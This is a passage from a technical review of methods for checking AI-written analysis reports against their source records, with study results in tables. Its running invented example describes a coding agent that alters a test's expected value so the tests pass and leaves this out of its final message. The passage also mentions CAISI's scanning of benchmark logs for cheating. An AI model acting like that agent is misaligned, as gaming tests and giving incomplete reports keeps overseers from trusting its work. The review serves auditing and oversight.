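| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.5% | 24.9% | 38.6% |

In one answer, Claude Opus 5 advised low-dose aspirin for a pregnant patient "from 12 weeks' gestation". Its quotation supported the aspirin and the dose but did not mention when to start. Most failures also added a detail that the quotation did not cover. An auditor who checked only the quotations would put Claude Opus 5's unsupported-claim rate at 62.9%, but the search lowered it to 14.9%.

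Long claims did worse than short ones, so asking for one fact per sentence should help. But Claude Opus 5 trailed GPT-5.4 even on claims of similar length, so length explains only part of the gap between them. When Zhang and colleagues told the models to quote evidence for every point of a claim, most improved, but a gap remained.

### Structured fields and the option not to answer

Structured fields are named slots for particular facts, such as a count or a category, that let a program compare an answer with the record without interpreting a sentence. If the invented report had a field for the number of test runs, a program could count the runs in the log and correct the reported three to four. Some systems also require the component to state what type of evidence supports each claim.

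A correctly filled field can still contain a false statement. *Finding Errors Is Not Enough* (2026) tested whether the explanations and fields that a model returned with its sentiment labels helped verify those labels, and found no reliable gain. Fields make checking easier only when the checker compares them with the record, not just with more output from the same model.

A set of categories also needs a place for cases that don't fit. Dubois and colleagues suggest an "other" category with an explanation, since it can surface behaviour that nobody anticipated. A separate "cannot tell" category lets a component report that the record does not settle the question. Without it, a component asked about the agent's motive has to pick an answer even when the record doesn't support one.

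Averaging results can hide uncertain answers. In one of its examples, Meridian Labs converts "yes" to 1, "no" to 0 and "unsure" to 0.5. A hundred unsure answers then have the same average as fifty yeses and fifty noes, so it helps to report the number of unsure answers separately.

An AI component may still report unsupported findings when it is allowed to report none. In *Evidence-Grounded LLM-Assisted Android Mobile Forensic Reporting* (2026), three language models wrote six reports on the contents of Android phones in two cases. Of the 612 claims in those reports, 163 were unsupported. One case contained no facts that the models were allowed to report, but they still produced unsupported findings. Having a program remove findings that lack verified evidence is safer than relying on the component to omit them.

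### A log of the steps

Citations show where a claim came from, but not which records the component skipped. Transluce built its analysis tool partly for this reason. Its *Introducing Analysis Plans* (2026) explains that coding agents analysing data may misread it, make unjustified assumptions or cherry-pick examples, and that none of this is apparent in the final output.

In METR's investigation, analysis agents wrote well over a thousand pages, which were often hard to understand and did not highlight the most important findings. One agent missed a large amount of data while preparing a figure, and the investigators didn't notice for some time. METR still considers the agents' help essential, because people could not have read the logs in the time available.

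A useful log of steps records which data the component selected, the exact prompts and models it used, and how it combined the results. Someone else can then rerun the selection and find out what it left out.

### Three formats in use

Inspect Scout has the simplest of the three formats. In its documentation's worked example, a user asks for help hacking into a neighbour's WiFi in message 1, and the assistant declines in message 2. The scanner has to decide whether the assistant refused. By default, the prompt asks for an explanation with message numbers, followed by a last line containing only the answer. The software turns the response into four parts:

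| Part of the result | Content in the example |
|---|---|
| Value | True |
| Answer | "yes" |
| Explanation | The assistant clearly refused in message 2, which was an appropriate response to a request for potentially harmful information |
| References | A link to message 2, using its permanent identifier |

A reader can click the link and confirm the refusal in a few seconds, but the link itself only establishes that message 2 exists, so the reader has to judge whether it contains a refusal. The explanation also includes an unrequested opinion that the refusal was appropriate. The format does not separate this opinion from the factual finding, so the auditor has to do it. A designer can add fields, but the default prompt has no instruction to include quotations.

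According to CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025), each reviewing model receives the full log, the original score, the intended solution and a list of ways to cheat on the benchmark. The list includes examples of what does and doesn't count, and an "other" category. For each kind of cheating it finds, the model returns a confidence from 1 to 10, a justification and the relevant message numbers. CAISI combines the scores of several models and, in its published results, counts cases with an average confidence of at least 5.

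Disagreement between the reviewers is useful, and CAISI used it during development to find unclear rules. The average score hides this disagreement. Confidence scores of 9, 5 and 1 have the same average as three 5s, although they range from near certainty to almost none. A report in this format should therefore include each model's score and justification. The format also gives little help in finding missed cheating, because a log that no reviewer flags has no justification to check. To find those cases, someone has to read a sample of unflagged logs, which is part of validating any scanner.

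CAISI contributed several of its practices to Dubois and colleagues' guide and helped shape the features of Inspect Scout, according to CAISI's *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations*. CAISI's experience therefore does not independently confirm the guide's advice.

Transluce's analysis plans deal with whole collections of logs. A plan is a short program with two kinds of step. Query steps select, group or count data by fixed rules, so they give the same result each time on the same data. Reading steps send data to a language model, which can return fixed categories as well as prose with citations. An example in Transluce's *Analysis Plans* has four steps:

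1. A query selects the first 100 logs in order of their identifiers.
2. A language model reads each log separately and summarises the agent's mistakes in one or two sentences.
3. A query gathers the 100 summaries.
4. A second language model sorts them into five to ten categories.

An auditor can see how the first step chose the 100 logs and ask whether they are typical. The plan also shows the prompt used in each reading step, and an organisation can require a person to approve these steps before they run. Rerunning an unchanged plan does not test its reliability, because the software reuses the stored answers.

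The fourth step summarizes summaries, so its citations don't lead straight to the logs. Transluce warns that a step can cite only what it receives directly, and the second model receives the summaries, not the logs. If a summary reports a mistake that isn't in the log, the final category can cite that summary correctly and still be wrong. To find the error, an auditor has to follow the plan back to step 2 and open the original log.

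Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, measured how often components made mistakes in three systems that research a topic on the web and write a report. Components that worked on one document at a time made mistakes in 0.9% to 14.9% of sampled outputs. In one system, AI-Q, the component that summarised all the documents from a search made mistakes in 62.0% of its sentences, and the one that turned those summaries into research notes did so in 70.8%. These figures include missing citations as well as hallucinated claims, and the components used different models, so repeated summarising may not fully explain the higher rates. In another system, the final report sometimes cited the intermediate notes instead of the sources.

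When Hirsch and colleagues replaced AI-Q's research notes with original extracts, the share of claims supported by their citations rose from 64.5% to 69.7%. Each figure has a standard error of about four percentage points, so the true gain could be much smaller. Passing the original extracts to the last component is still a good precaution, since it gives that component source text to cite.

A plan also cannot prevent all cherry-picking, since someone could try ten plans and publish the one with the most striking result. Dubois and colleagues advise drawing conclusions from statistics for the whole set of logs and using examples only as illustrations. Transluce warns that a language model asked how two logs differ is likely to produce a difference even when there isn't a valid one. One of METR's analysis agents invented several differences between two sets of logs. Transluce suggests having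 the model measure each log separately and then comparing the measurements.

### Templates, free prose and mixtures

With a fixed template, a program inserts values into prewritten sentences, such as "The agent ran the tests 4 times." Each sentence is correct if the value and the template are correct, and the designer knows beforehand which facts every report will cover. But a template cannot include anything its designer did not anticipate, so it would have missed GPT-4o's outburst about chestnuts. Free prose can describe such surprises, but every sentence needs checking.

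*FinVeriQA* (2026), a system that answers questions about companies' finances, combines the two. Code first calculates the relevant figures and stores them as notes. A language model then writes three to six sentences from the notes and other sources, with a citation code that identifies the type of evidence. A program rejects any draft containing a number that is not in the notes and replaces it with text built directly from them, so every number the user sees comes from code.

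The program checks the words around the numbers less strictly than the numbers themselves. It does not check whether a note concerns the right company, so a correct revenue figure attached to the wrong company would pass. It also does not check whether a cited passage supports its sentence or whether the answer covers the whole question.

For most analysis components, a mixture is probably the best choice. A program should fill in whatever it can calculate, and the language model should write only the parts that need interpretation. For the invented log of the coding agent, such a report might look like this:

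| Part of the report | Content | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Test runs | 4 (messages 8–9, 14–15, 20–21 and 25–26) | A program counts the runs |
| Files edited | dates.py and the test file | A program reads the edit commands |
| User's restriction | Leave the tests unchanged (message 1) | Open message 1 |
| Main finding | The leap-day test failed after both rounds of edits to dates.py (14–15, 20–21). The agent then changed the test's expected value (23–24), and all the tests passed (25–26). | Compare each sentence with the cited messages |
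| Disclosure | The agent mentioned the change in message 27 but not in its final message (30) | Open both messages |
| Intent to deceive | Cannot tell. The agent wrote that the expected value looked wrong (22). | Open message 22 and look for other stated reasons |
| Whether the function now works | Cannot tell | Test the function against a correct expected value |

This version contains all four facts the auditor listed as important, so its coverage is 100%, up from 25% for the original report. A designer could add a field for other observations, where the model can describe anything unexpected as long as it quotes the message.

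## Checking a report against tables, numbers and structured data

When the source record is a table, a database or the output of another program, a program can do much of the checking. Such a program is fast, gives the same answer every time and is unaffected by how fluent a sentence is. But it can compare only what someone has first put into a comparable form, and many errors go undetected at that stage.

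### The steps of an exact check

Suppose a component reports on late payments at two branches of a lender, using this invented table.

| Branch | Accounts in March | Late in March | Accounts in April | Late in April |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | 400 | 20 | 500 | 30 |
| South | 250 | 20 | 200 | 14 |

The auditor first lists the record identifiers, branch names, months and cell values that the report may mention. A program then flags anything not on a list, such as a third branch when the table has only two. This test is weak by itself. "South had 20 late accounts in April" would pass because it uses only listed names and numbers, but 20 is South's figure for March. *Beyond fabrication* (2026), which deals with papers by AI research agents, calls such figures misattributed numbers. It argues that checking whether a value is present misses the errors that matter most.

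The next step is therefore to match each number to a particular cell. *FinGround* (2026) describes a system that checks answers about company finances. It extracts the value, unit, period and entity from each numerical claim and looks for a table cell that matches them exactly. Under that rule the claim about South fails, because the cell for South's late accounts in April contains 14.

Some correct figures don't appear in any table cell because the component calculated them. The checker then has to work out which formula the claim implies, fetch the inputs and repeat the calculation. FinGround does this with a library of 47 formulas and allows a difference of 0.5% for rounding. Its F1 score on such claims, which combines false alarms and missed cases, was 90.2%.

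The last step tests the words around the number. Each of these claims about the invented table contains a different error:

| Claim | What the table gives | Error |
|---|---|---|
| South had 20 late accounts in April. | 14 in April, 20 in March | Period |
| In April, 6.5% of all accounts were late. | (30 + 14) ÷ (500 + 200) = 6.3% | Calculation (6.5% is the average of the two branches' rates) |
| South's late rate rose. | It fell from 8% to 7% | Direction |
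| North's late rate rose by 1%. | It rose from 5% to 6%, which is one percentage point, or 20% | Unit |
| North had the highest late rate in April. | North 6%, South 7% | Rank (North had more late accounts, but a lower rate) |

A rounding tolerance should apply only to calculated quantities. The years 2024 and 2025 differ by 0.05%, so a checker that allowed a 0.5% difference everywhere would accept the wrong year.

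The designer should also choose the tolerance before seeing the report. In *Proof-Carrying Numbers (PCN)*, Solatorio (2025) proposes that a language model link each number it writes to a stored fact with an entity, date and unit. The software that displays the answer then compares the two. Its settings can require an exact match, allow rounding, accept equivalents such as "K" for thousands, or accept a near match if the text says "about". It marks only the numbers that pass as verified. The same number can pass or fail depending on the setting. The paper's introduction treats 6% as a wrong answer for Philippine growth in 2024, because the official figure is 5.7%, but a later example accepts 6 under a rule that allows rounding to whole numbers.

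### Turning sentences into tests

Researchers were checking text against tables well before current language models existed. In *Challenges in Data-to-Document Generation*, Wiseman, Shieber and Rush (2017) trained a model to extract facts from computer-written summaries of basketball games so that a program could compare them with the game statistics. In Thomson and Reiter's 2020 annotation protocol, people marked each error in such summaries and classified it, for example as a wrong number or a wrong name. General-purpose language models have since largely replaced specialized extractors, and they can also write the comparison code. Human annotation remains useful mainly for testing automated checkers.

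*MM-ReportBench* (2026) tests reports generated from tables. A language model turns each numerical claim into a question with the claimed value as its answer. Three other models then independently write and run database queries to answer it, and the claim passes if at least two agree within 1%. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) requires agreement earlier, when claims are extracted. Two models from different developers extract numerical statements from a scientific paper, and a program keeps only those for which the models' quoted passage, number and kind of check all match. Ordinary code then tests totals, percentages, ratios, differences and other relations. Requiring agreement should reduce false alarms, but it also discards errors that only one extractor noticed, so the system makes another model call to look for what both missed.

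Extraction can also lose the part of a sentence that is wrong. In *ChartFI* (2026), a study of chart descriptions, a model sometimes reduced "significantly increase" to "increases" before the code ran, so a sentence that exaggerated a tiny rise would pass. The designer can avoid this by defining in advance how large a change must be to count as significant, or by leaving such words to a separate check of the text.

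A query can also run correctly but measure the wrong thing. The business reporting system in *From Question-First to Analyst-First* (2026) reruns the query behind each figure and withholds any figure it cannot reproduce. The paper acknowledges that this checks the arithmetic but not whether the measure is defined correctly. If a query for "active customers" counts everyone who ever opened an account, rerunning it will return the same misleading number.

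*DataSTORM* (2026) measured errors in queries separately from errors in reporting their results. One of its researchers examined 50 numerical claims from 18 reports, along with the queries behind them. None of the queries was substantively wrong, but 10% of the claims misreported the results and another 4% were unclear. The sample is small, but it suggests that the final sentence is worth checking against the query result even when the query is sound.

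### VERITYGATE and its four gates

VERITYGATE, Gupta's checker for explanations of credit card selections, shows how an exact check works and how easily people can misread its results. An optimisation program first chooses one to three cards to suit someone's spending. VERITYGATE then converts the program's output into numbered pieces of evidence, typically 14 to 22. Each piece has a type, such as which card wins a spending category or when a card's fee pays for itself, and lists the names and numbers that the explanation may use.

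A language model then writes the explanation as a series of claims. With each claim it must declare the claim's type and the evidence, names and numbers that it relies on. A program puts these declarations through four tests, which Gupta calls gates:

| Gate | What has to be true |
|---|---|
| Evidence | Every cited piece of evidence exists |
| Names | Every declared card, category or currency is on the list |
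| Numbers | Every declared number matches a listed one character for character |
| Evidence type | The claim cites the type of evidence that its own type requires |

In one of Gupta's simplified examples, the program passes a claim that the US Bank Altitude Go card earns $1,031.00 with no fee. The card and the amount are both listed, and the claim cites evidence about fees, as any claim that justifies a fee must. The program rejects another claim that the Citi Strata Elite card beats Amex Gold on dining by $691.60. The amount is listed and the evidence is of the right type, but Amex Gold is not on the list of names for that case. The program can send the rejected claim back to the model, with the reason it failed, for one attempt at repair, but readers see only the claims that pass.

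Gupta tested three models on 150 cases, made from 50 artificial spending profiles with three goals each.

| Model | Claims rejected before repair | Claims rejected after repair | Passing claims per explanation, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 80.3% | 72.0% | 1.60, 1.74 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 59.9% | 58.7% | 4.29, 3.58 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 47.9% | 45.7% | 7.15, 6.67 |

Repair helped GPT-4o-mini most, and Llama's improvement could be due to chance. Llama and Claude produced fewer passing claims after repair, so readers got less verified information even though the rejection rate fell. A second repair pass gave Claude no clear gain. About a quarter of GPT-4o-mini's explanations still had no passing claims after repair, so a deployed system would need a fallback, such as a fixed template.

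### Why a rejected claim may be true and a passing claim false

Claude's rejection rate of 47.9% is not a hallucination rate, because almost all of the rejections came from the rule about evidence types. Before repair, Claude declared no unlisted names or numbers and cited nonexistent evidence only once. The prompt gave the type of each piece of evidence, but the type that each kind of claim had to cite appeared only in the error messages sent during repair. When Gupta reran a small part of the test, 138 of the 139 claims that broke the evidence-type rule had cited evidence, but not of the required type.

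Formatting caused other rejections. The program compared numbers as strings of characters, so it rejected 2400.0 when the list contained 2400.00. GPT-4o-mini's 388 number errors before repair include mismatches like this one, so the total does not measure how often the model stated a wrong amount. Converting both strings to numbers before comparing them would avoid the problem.

A claim that passes all four gates can still be wrong, because the program checks only what the model declares about the claim, not the sentence itself. One claim mentioned "general purchases", which was not a permitted name, but it passed because the model had declared no names or numbers for the program to test.

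A more basic gap in the design is that the program compares each number with a list for the whole case, not with the evidence that the claim cites. A correct amount attached to the wrong card would pass if both were on the lists, and so would a comparison that named the wrong winner. Linking each value to its card and category would catch these errors only if the program also checked the sentence itself.

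Gupta had three people with computing backgrounds judge 25 claims, ten that the program had passed and 15 that it had rejected under the first three gates. The raters agreed with one another 74% of the time on average, but their majority verdict matched the program's on only half of the 24 usable claims. Gupta attributes most of this gap to five claims on which all three raters disagreed with the program, four involving number formats and the one about general purchases, but those five account for fewer than half of the 12 disagreements. In a separate test of the rule about evidence types, the majority agreed with 22 of 25 rejections. That sample contained only rejected claims, so it cannot show how often the rule passes a bad one.

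Gupta also asked GPT-4o to judge which of two explanations was more useful. One contained only claims that had passed the gates, and the other came from a model that had seen only a short summary of the evidence. GPT-4o judged 150 pairs in both orders. It chose the first explanation in 83% of its judgements, and it reversed its preference in 66% of pairs when the order changed. In the remaining pairs, it clearly favoured the unchecked explanations. This is a good reason not to measure faithfulness with a preference score. But GPT-4o never saw the evidence, so the test doesn't show how well a language model would check claims if it were given the table.

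VERITYGATE is a single-author study in one domain. Gupta did not compare it with a fixed template or other checkers, or test whether a model could deliberately write misleading claims that pass its checks. Its rejection rates may not carry over to other domains, but its speed probably will, since the program checked a typical set of 14 claims in about nine millionths of a second.

### Evidence contracts for housing reports

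Kim and Hwang apply more of their controls before the report is written. Their reports concern South Korean housing contracts in which a tenant pays a large deposit and a public institution guarantees its return. A forecasting model predicts what share of a region's guarantees will result in accidents, such as a landlord's default, in the following month.

Before a language model writes the report, a program fills in what Kim and Hwang call an evidence contract. It contains the risk forecast, the recent average, the direction of change, the main drivers, the important periods, similar past cases, high-risk past cases and any warnings about small samples. The direction is "Up" if the forecast is at least three percentage points above the average for the last three months, "Down" if it is at least three points below, and "Flat" otherwise. In one example, the average is 32.92% and the forecast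 is 23.71%, a fall of 9.21 points. The direction is therefore "Down", and any report that describes the risk as rising fails the check.

Kim and Hwang tested eight language models on 24 synthetic cases, because the real records are confidential. Each model wrote a full report under three conditions: with the raw data alone, with the raw data and the contract, and with both plus a set order for the report.

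| What the report had to do | Raw data | With contract | With contract and set order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the main driver | 90.6% | 98.4% | 100.0% |
| Mention the important period | 21.9% | 62.0% | 90.6% |
| Give the exact figures behind the direction | 70.8% | 87.5% | 100.0% |
| Handle the high-risk past case correctly | 77.1% | 86.5% | 91.7% |

These improvements are large, but some of them reflect better coverage more than less hallucination. For example, a report written from raw data could fail the second test by saying nothing about the period. Even with the most structured input, about one report in twelve mishandled the high-risk case, so the contract did not remove the need for later checking. Kim and Hwang chose the 24 cases to cover different conditions, so the pass rates don't estimate performance on a normal month's reports.

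The example report presented as passing the audit says that the average loan-to-value ratio of 87.38% is 1.30 points below its peak of 88.67%, but those figures differ by 1.29 points. The discrepancy may come from rounding after the subtraction. A check that recalculated from the displayed figures would still have flagged it, and a reader who did the subtraction might reasonably wonder whether the report contained other errors.

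Kim and Hwang showed a report to 51 analysts and other practitioners. About 90% agreed that it was presented in a way they could check, but only 62.7% agreed that it helped them detect errors or overstatements. Everyone saw the same report and there was no comparison group, so the results are opinions about checking and don't show that people caught more errors.

### DeepFaith's incident reports

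*DeepFaith* (Phan, Nguyen and Bauschert, 2026) checks reports on long, multi-stage attacks against computer networks. An automated defence system estimates the stage of the attack, picks out the important events and their times, and gives a reason for its chosen response. DeepFaith turns this output into labelled text and instructs a language model to write the report only from that text. DeepFaith then splits the report into claims and calculates the share that match a fact in the evidence. If the share is below 0.8, the model writes the report again.

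In simulated attacks on a test network, 92% of DeepFaith's claims had support, compared with 68% when the same model received the defence system's output without DeepFaith's preparation. DeepFaith also raised the share of events with a timestamp on the list of key times from 60% to 88%. That measure does not test whether the time belongs to the event, so a report that swapped the times of two events could still get a perfect score.

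The main weakness is that Phan and colleagues use the same score to accept reports and to evaluate the system. This does not explain most of the gain, since 86% of claims were still supported when they removed the final check. But they do not describe how the program matches a claim to a fact, and they did not compare its judgements with human ones.

Phan and colleagues' results for a template baseline give reason to doubt the matching. The template copied the evidence into fixed sentences, so it should have had almost no unsupported claims, but its rate was 28%. In their separate error analysis, its hallucinated-event rate was only 5.2%, even though they define a hallucinated event as a claim that matches nothing in the evidence. Either the template was badly built or the matching rejected many supported claims.

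The threshold is also lenient, because a report can pass with a fifth of its claims unsupported. In the worked example, the system accepts a report that scores 0.83. For decisions such as disconnecting a server, it would be safer to remove or correct each unsupported claim, even in a report with a high score. The main results come from Llama 2 13B, a model from 2023, so the absolute rates are weak evidence about current models.

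### Explanations built on feature attributions

Explanations of a classifier's output are usually based on attribution values such as SHAP. To check an explanation, a language model extracts the value, sign (whether the feature pushed the prediction up or down) and importance rank that it gives for each feature it mentions. A program then compares these with the attribution table. For the refused loan described earlier, the correct entry for the loan's length would be 48 months, against the applicant, ranked first.

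Van den Bulck and colleagues measured all three for explanations of 400 decisions about credit, promotion, school support and law school admission.

| Model | Value correct | Sign correct | Rank correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.9% | 98.6% | 92.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 99.8% | 94.4% | 90.6% |
| Mistral Large | 95.0% | 89.7% | 80.5% |
| Ministral 14B | 92.9% | 76.2% | 72.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 95.5% | 71.2% | 72.5% |

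All five models copied values fairly well, so an audit that checked only the numbers would have missed the worst errors. In the credit data, no checking account, no known savings and a "critical" credit history all counted in the applicant's favour, and GPT-4o-mini never described these correctly. Most ranking errors put the right three features in the wrong order.

An average can also hide which people get the wrong explanations. In the promotion cases, GPT-4o-mini gave the most important feature the correct sign for 70% of men but only 37% of women. The mistake about work experience described earlier caused this gap, because more of the women had one to five years of experience. Telling the model that a young employee was older made no real difference, which suggests that the error came from the work record and not from the age label. An auditor should therefore compare error rates between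 groups even when the component never sees a protected characteristic.

The extraction step also introduces errors. Van den Bulck and colleagues used an extraction model from a developer whose models had written none of the explanations, and they withheld the correct answers from it. When they checked 100 extractions by hand, 94 were completely correct. An auditor can use a check like this to correct the final error rate for extraction mistakes.

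An audit also needs a rule for vague wording, such as "a long repayment period" with no number given. Van den Bulck and colleagues leave a feature described this way out of the value score, while He and Martens (2026), in *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives*, count it as correct. For an explanation with one right value, one wrong value and one vague description, accuracy is 50% under the first rule and 67% under the second. Scores from different studies are comparable only if the studies treat unstated values the same way.

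He and Martens also tested whether a model could repair faulty explanations. Their checker flagged 30 of 100 explanations written by a DeepSeek model. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then rewrote those 30, using feedback on which features had the wrong sign, rank or value. After two rewrites, three still failed. Repair may have worked better here than in VERITYGATE because most of the errors were specific mistakes in the text rather than breaches of an unfamiliar citation rule.

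The result is less certain than it looks, because the same checker supplied the corrections and the final score. The checker also sometimes gave different results for the same text, and had flagged 31 of the original explanations in an earlier run. Some of the flagged explanations were arguably correct but described several features in similar terms, such as "slightly" and "minor", which left the order of the features unclear. A majority vote among five extracting models improved the results for four of the five models tested.

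Editing for style undid much of the benefit. When He and Martens added another model to improve the flow of the text, 25 or 28 explanations, depending on the design, still failed after two rewrites. That model sometimes suggested grouping similar features, which changed their order, or reversing a feature's influence to fit common sense. Any check for faithfulness should therefore come after the last edit.

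Pratama and Tseng (2026), in *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, add a coverage test, which checks whether the explanation names the most important feature. They describe an applicant with an income of $92,000 who asked to borrow the same amount for a business venture. The classifier put the risk of default at 94%, mainly because of the size of the loan. A small language model's explanation omitted the loan size and attributed the high risk to the applicant's age, income and venture, although the attributions showed that all three lowered it. Simple tests of sign and coverage would have blocked this explanation. This is a single case from a model with only 2.7 billion parameters, so it can't be used to estimate a failure rate.

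The attribution table can itself be unreliable. Pratama and Tseng compared SHAP with LIME, another attribution method, on the same classifier. The two methods had eight of their top ten features in common, but LIME's top feature ranked eleventh under SHAP. A claim that one feature mattered most can therefore match one table and contradict the other, so an explanation should name the method behind its ranking.

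## Checking a report against logs, transcripts and other text

When the source record is a log, a transcript or a set of notes, most claims have no table cell that a program can look up. A person or a language model has to read the relevant passages and judge whether they support the claim. Researchers call the usual procedure "decompose-then-verify". In full, it has six steps:

1. Split the report into claims.
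2. Rewrite each claim so that a reader can understand it without the rest of the report.
3. Drop statements that assert nothing checkable, such as advice and opinions.
4. Find the passages in the source record that bear on each claim.
5. Judge whether those passages support the claim.
6. Combine the judgements into a result for the whole report.

### The procedure applied to the invented report

The scanner's report on the coding agent is already a list of short claims, but some need editing before the auditor checks them. Claim 4, "The agent changed the test to deceive the user", asserts both an action and a motive. Claim 1 already covers the action, so the auditor keeps only the motive in claim 4. In claim 6, the auditor replaces "the function" with parse_date and "now" with "at the end of the log".

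| Claim after rewriting | Messages to read | Judgement |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The coding agent edited the test file. | 23–24 | Supported |
| 2. The agent ran the tests three times. | All messages, to find every test run | Unsupported (there were four runs) |
| 3. The agent wrote, "I'll just make the test pass." | All messages, by text search | Unsupported (no match) |
| 4. The agent's purpose in changing the test was to deceive the user. | 1, 22–24, 27 and 30 | Unsupported (the only stated reason is a different one) |
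| 5. The agent never mentioned in messages 1–30 that it had changed a test. | All messages | Unsupported (message 27 mentions it) |
| 6. At the end of the log, parse_date handles leap days correctly. | 10–26 | Unsupported (the test passed only after its expected value changed) |

The unsupported-claim rate is still 5/6, or 83%, because the auditor discards no claims at step 3. The log can neither confirm nor refute claims 4 and 6, but both assert facts, and asserting a fact without evidence is the error that the audit should catch. Discarding them would lower the rate to 3/4, or 75%. The auditor should leave out opinions, such as "The agent's behaviour is worrying."

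### Splitting the report

In 2023, Min and colleagues introduced FActScore to measure the accuracy of biographies written by language models. A model splits each biography into "atomic facts" that each contain one piece of information, and the score is the share that Wikipedia supports. If the component's source record replaces Wikipedia, one minus this score is the rate of unsupported claims. In 2024, Song and colleagues introduced VeriScore, which extracts only verifiable claims.

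In *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification*, Magomere, Kochkina and colleagues (2026) compared the two methods with DyDecomp, which trains a model to decide when to split a text, and with a splitter they trained. The texts ranged from single sentences to long chatbot answers. The last column below is the average of the F1 scores for recognising supported and unsupported texts.

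| Splitting method | Claims per text | Macro-F1 of the final verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| FActScore | 22.92 | 65.5% |
| VeriScore | 8.33 | 69.8% |
| DyDecomp | 1.66 | 65.9% |
| Magomere and colleagues | 8.14 | 71.8% |

The comparison isn't exact, because DyDecomp used a different checker and some of the FActScore and VeriScore results came from an earlier study. Still, splitting text very finely or barely at all worked worse than splitting it moderately. FActScore's claims overlapped heavily, and some were trivial, such as "12 Feb. 2025 is a date". DyDecomp left most texts almost whole, and on the longest answers it recognised only 8% of the unsupported ones. Such answers usually mix true and false claims, and a search for evidence about the whole answer is less likely to find the passage that refutes a false claim.

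The trained splitter works on one sentence at a time, with two sentences of context on either side. It first determines whether the sentence contains anything verifiable. It then rewrites the sentence to stand alone, lists relationships such as cause, time and negation, and splits the sentence without losing them. Suppose a report includes the claim that the agent changed the test because the expected value looked wrong. A splitter that dropped the causal relationship could produce "The agent changed the test" and "The expected value looked wrong", leaving the agent's reason for the change unchecked.

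Magomere and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model to imitate a much larger one, then rewarded it for correct formatting, well-formed claims and accurate final verdicts. When they skipped the imitation stage and the reward for well-formed claims, the model made fewer, coarser claims and scored 64.9% on an unfamiliar dataset, below the 68.6% it scored with no training. A claim splitter that suits one checker may therefore not suit another. Most audits probably don't need the full training, since a 70-billion-parameter model with the same instructions and no extra training reached 71.3%.

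An auditor should still check the splitter's work by hand. In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs*, Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) used Gemini 2.5 Flash, a general-purpose Google model, to split answers about people, chemical elements, scientific laws, nerves and mountains into claims. Two of the researchers then examined 410 claims from 15 answers. They found one that misstated the answer and 13 that a reader could not understand alone, and the model had left out three claims. These errors are few, but encyclopedic facts are easier to separate than an account of why an agent did something.

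Other splitters have done worse. *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition* (2024) reports that, for one method, the original sentences supported only 86% of the claims extracted from them. An audit would hold the rest against a component that never made them, so the paper recommends discarding them. It also finds that FActScore's results depend on the splitting method, so two audits are comparable only if they split reports the same way.

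Rewriting can also introduce errors. If a report contains the sentence "it failed again" and the context doesn't show what failed, the splitter should not fill in a subject. Magomere and colleagues let their model mark a sentence as one it cannot make stand alone. A person should review these cases rather than drop them, because a claim that nobody can interpret is a fault in the report.

### Finding the evidence

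A component that cites message numbers tells the checker where to look first, but many claims have no citation of their own. Han, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *DEER*, measured how many. DEER is a benchmark of 50 report-writing tasks for AI systems that research a topic on the web. Its checker sorts every claim in a report into six types:

| Type | Claim | What the checker does |
|---|---|---|
| A | Has its own citation | Reads the cited source |
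| B | Depends on a source cited earlier in the same paragraph | Follows the link back to that source |
| C | Depends on a source cited in an earlier paragraph | Follows the link back to that source |
| D–F | Structural, internal to the report or without any source | Does not verify it |

In one example, a report cites a source for the claim that solar cells exceed 45% efficiency in laboratories. The next sentence, which has no citation, attributes the increase to layers of different materials. The checker links that sentence to the one before and tests it against the same source.

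Only 62.5% of the verifiable claims (types A to C) had their own citation, so a checker that read only those claims would have skipped the rest. DEER reached about 91% by following links back to recover citations for uncited claims. In a test on 131 uncited claims, about 71% of the recovered citations were correct. A wrong link can make a supported claim fail, but it doesn't automatically make a claim pass, because the checker still has to find support in the source.

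Type F claims need different treatment when the audit is of an analysis component. DEER gives the example of a report that claims, without a source, that the new panels can withstand a Category 4 hurricane. DEER leaves such claims out of its factuality score, so they lower only a separate measure of how much of the report has sources. That is reasonable for a web report, where the evidence could be anywhere. But an analysis component has a fixed source record, and if that record contains nothing about hurricanes, the claim is unsupported and should count in the rate.

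A checker can read each source in full or only the passages most relevant to a claim. DEER divides documents into passages of about 1,000 tokens and gives GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, the two most relevant to the claim. Compared with reading full documents, this cut the cost from $3.46 to $0.95 per thousand claims but lowered F1 from 91.6% to 87.3%. The saving is worthwhile for claims about a single event but not for claims about a whole log, because two passages cover only 2% of a log of 100,000 tokens.

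### Judging support

The two main kinds of automated checker are entailment models and prompted language models. An entailment model is trained to decide whether one text follows from another, and often whether the two contradict each other. It is usually small and gives a probability that an auditor can compare with a threshold. A prompted language model receives the claim, the passages and a written rule for judging the claim against them. It costs more to run, but it can follow a detailed rule and explain its verdict.

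With either kind, the checker should test whether the record supports the claim rather than whether the record contradicts it, because a fabricated claim may contradict nothing. Bouchard and colleagues found a related effect when they compared claims with other answers from the same model rather than with a source record. In all ten combinations of model and dataset, testing whether those answers entailed the claim identified errors better than testing whether they avoided contradicting it.

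The accuracy of entailment models depends heavily on text length. Magomere and colleagues used Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B, a model trained to check claims against documents. With their splitter, it reached a balanced accuracy of 81.7% on single sentences by ChatGPT but only 55.5% on long chatbot answers, where guessing would give 50%. These figures include errors in splitting and in finding evidence, so they don't measure the checker alone.

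*FECT* (Shin, Matharu and colleagues, 2025) makes a more direct comparison. Its benchmark contains 410 claims about invented contact-centre conversations, 65 of which the conversations do not support. The study tested 15 general-purpose models and two versions of HallOumi, an 8-billion-parameter model trained to detect hallucination. Each general-purpose model received either a one-line instruction or a detailed set of steps. The table gives F1 for finding the unsupported claims when the checker wrote out its reasoning before giving its verdict.

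| Checker | One-line instruction | Detailed steps |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o1 | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| GPT-4o | 0.76 | 0.84 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.82 | 0.76 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 0.29 | 0.31 |
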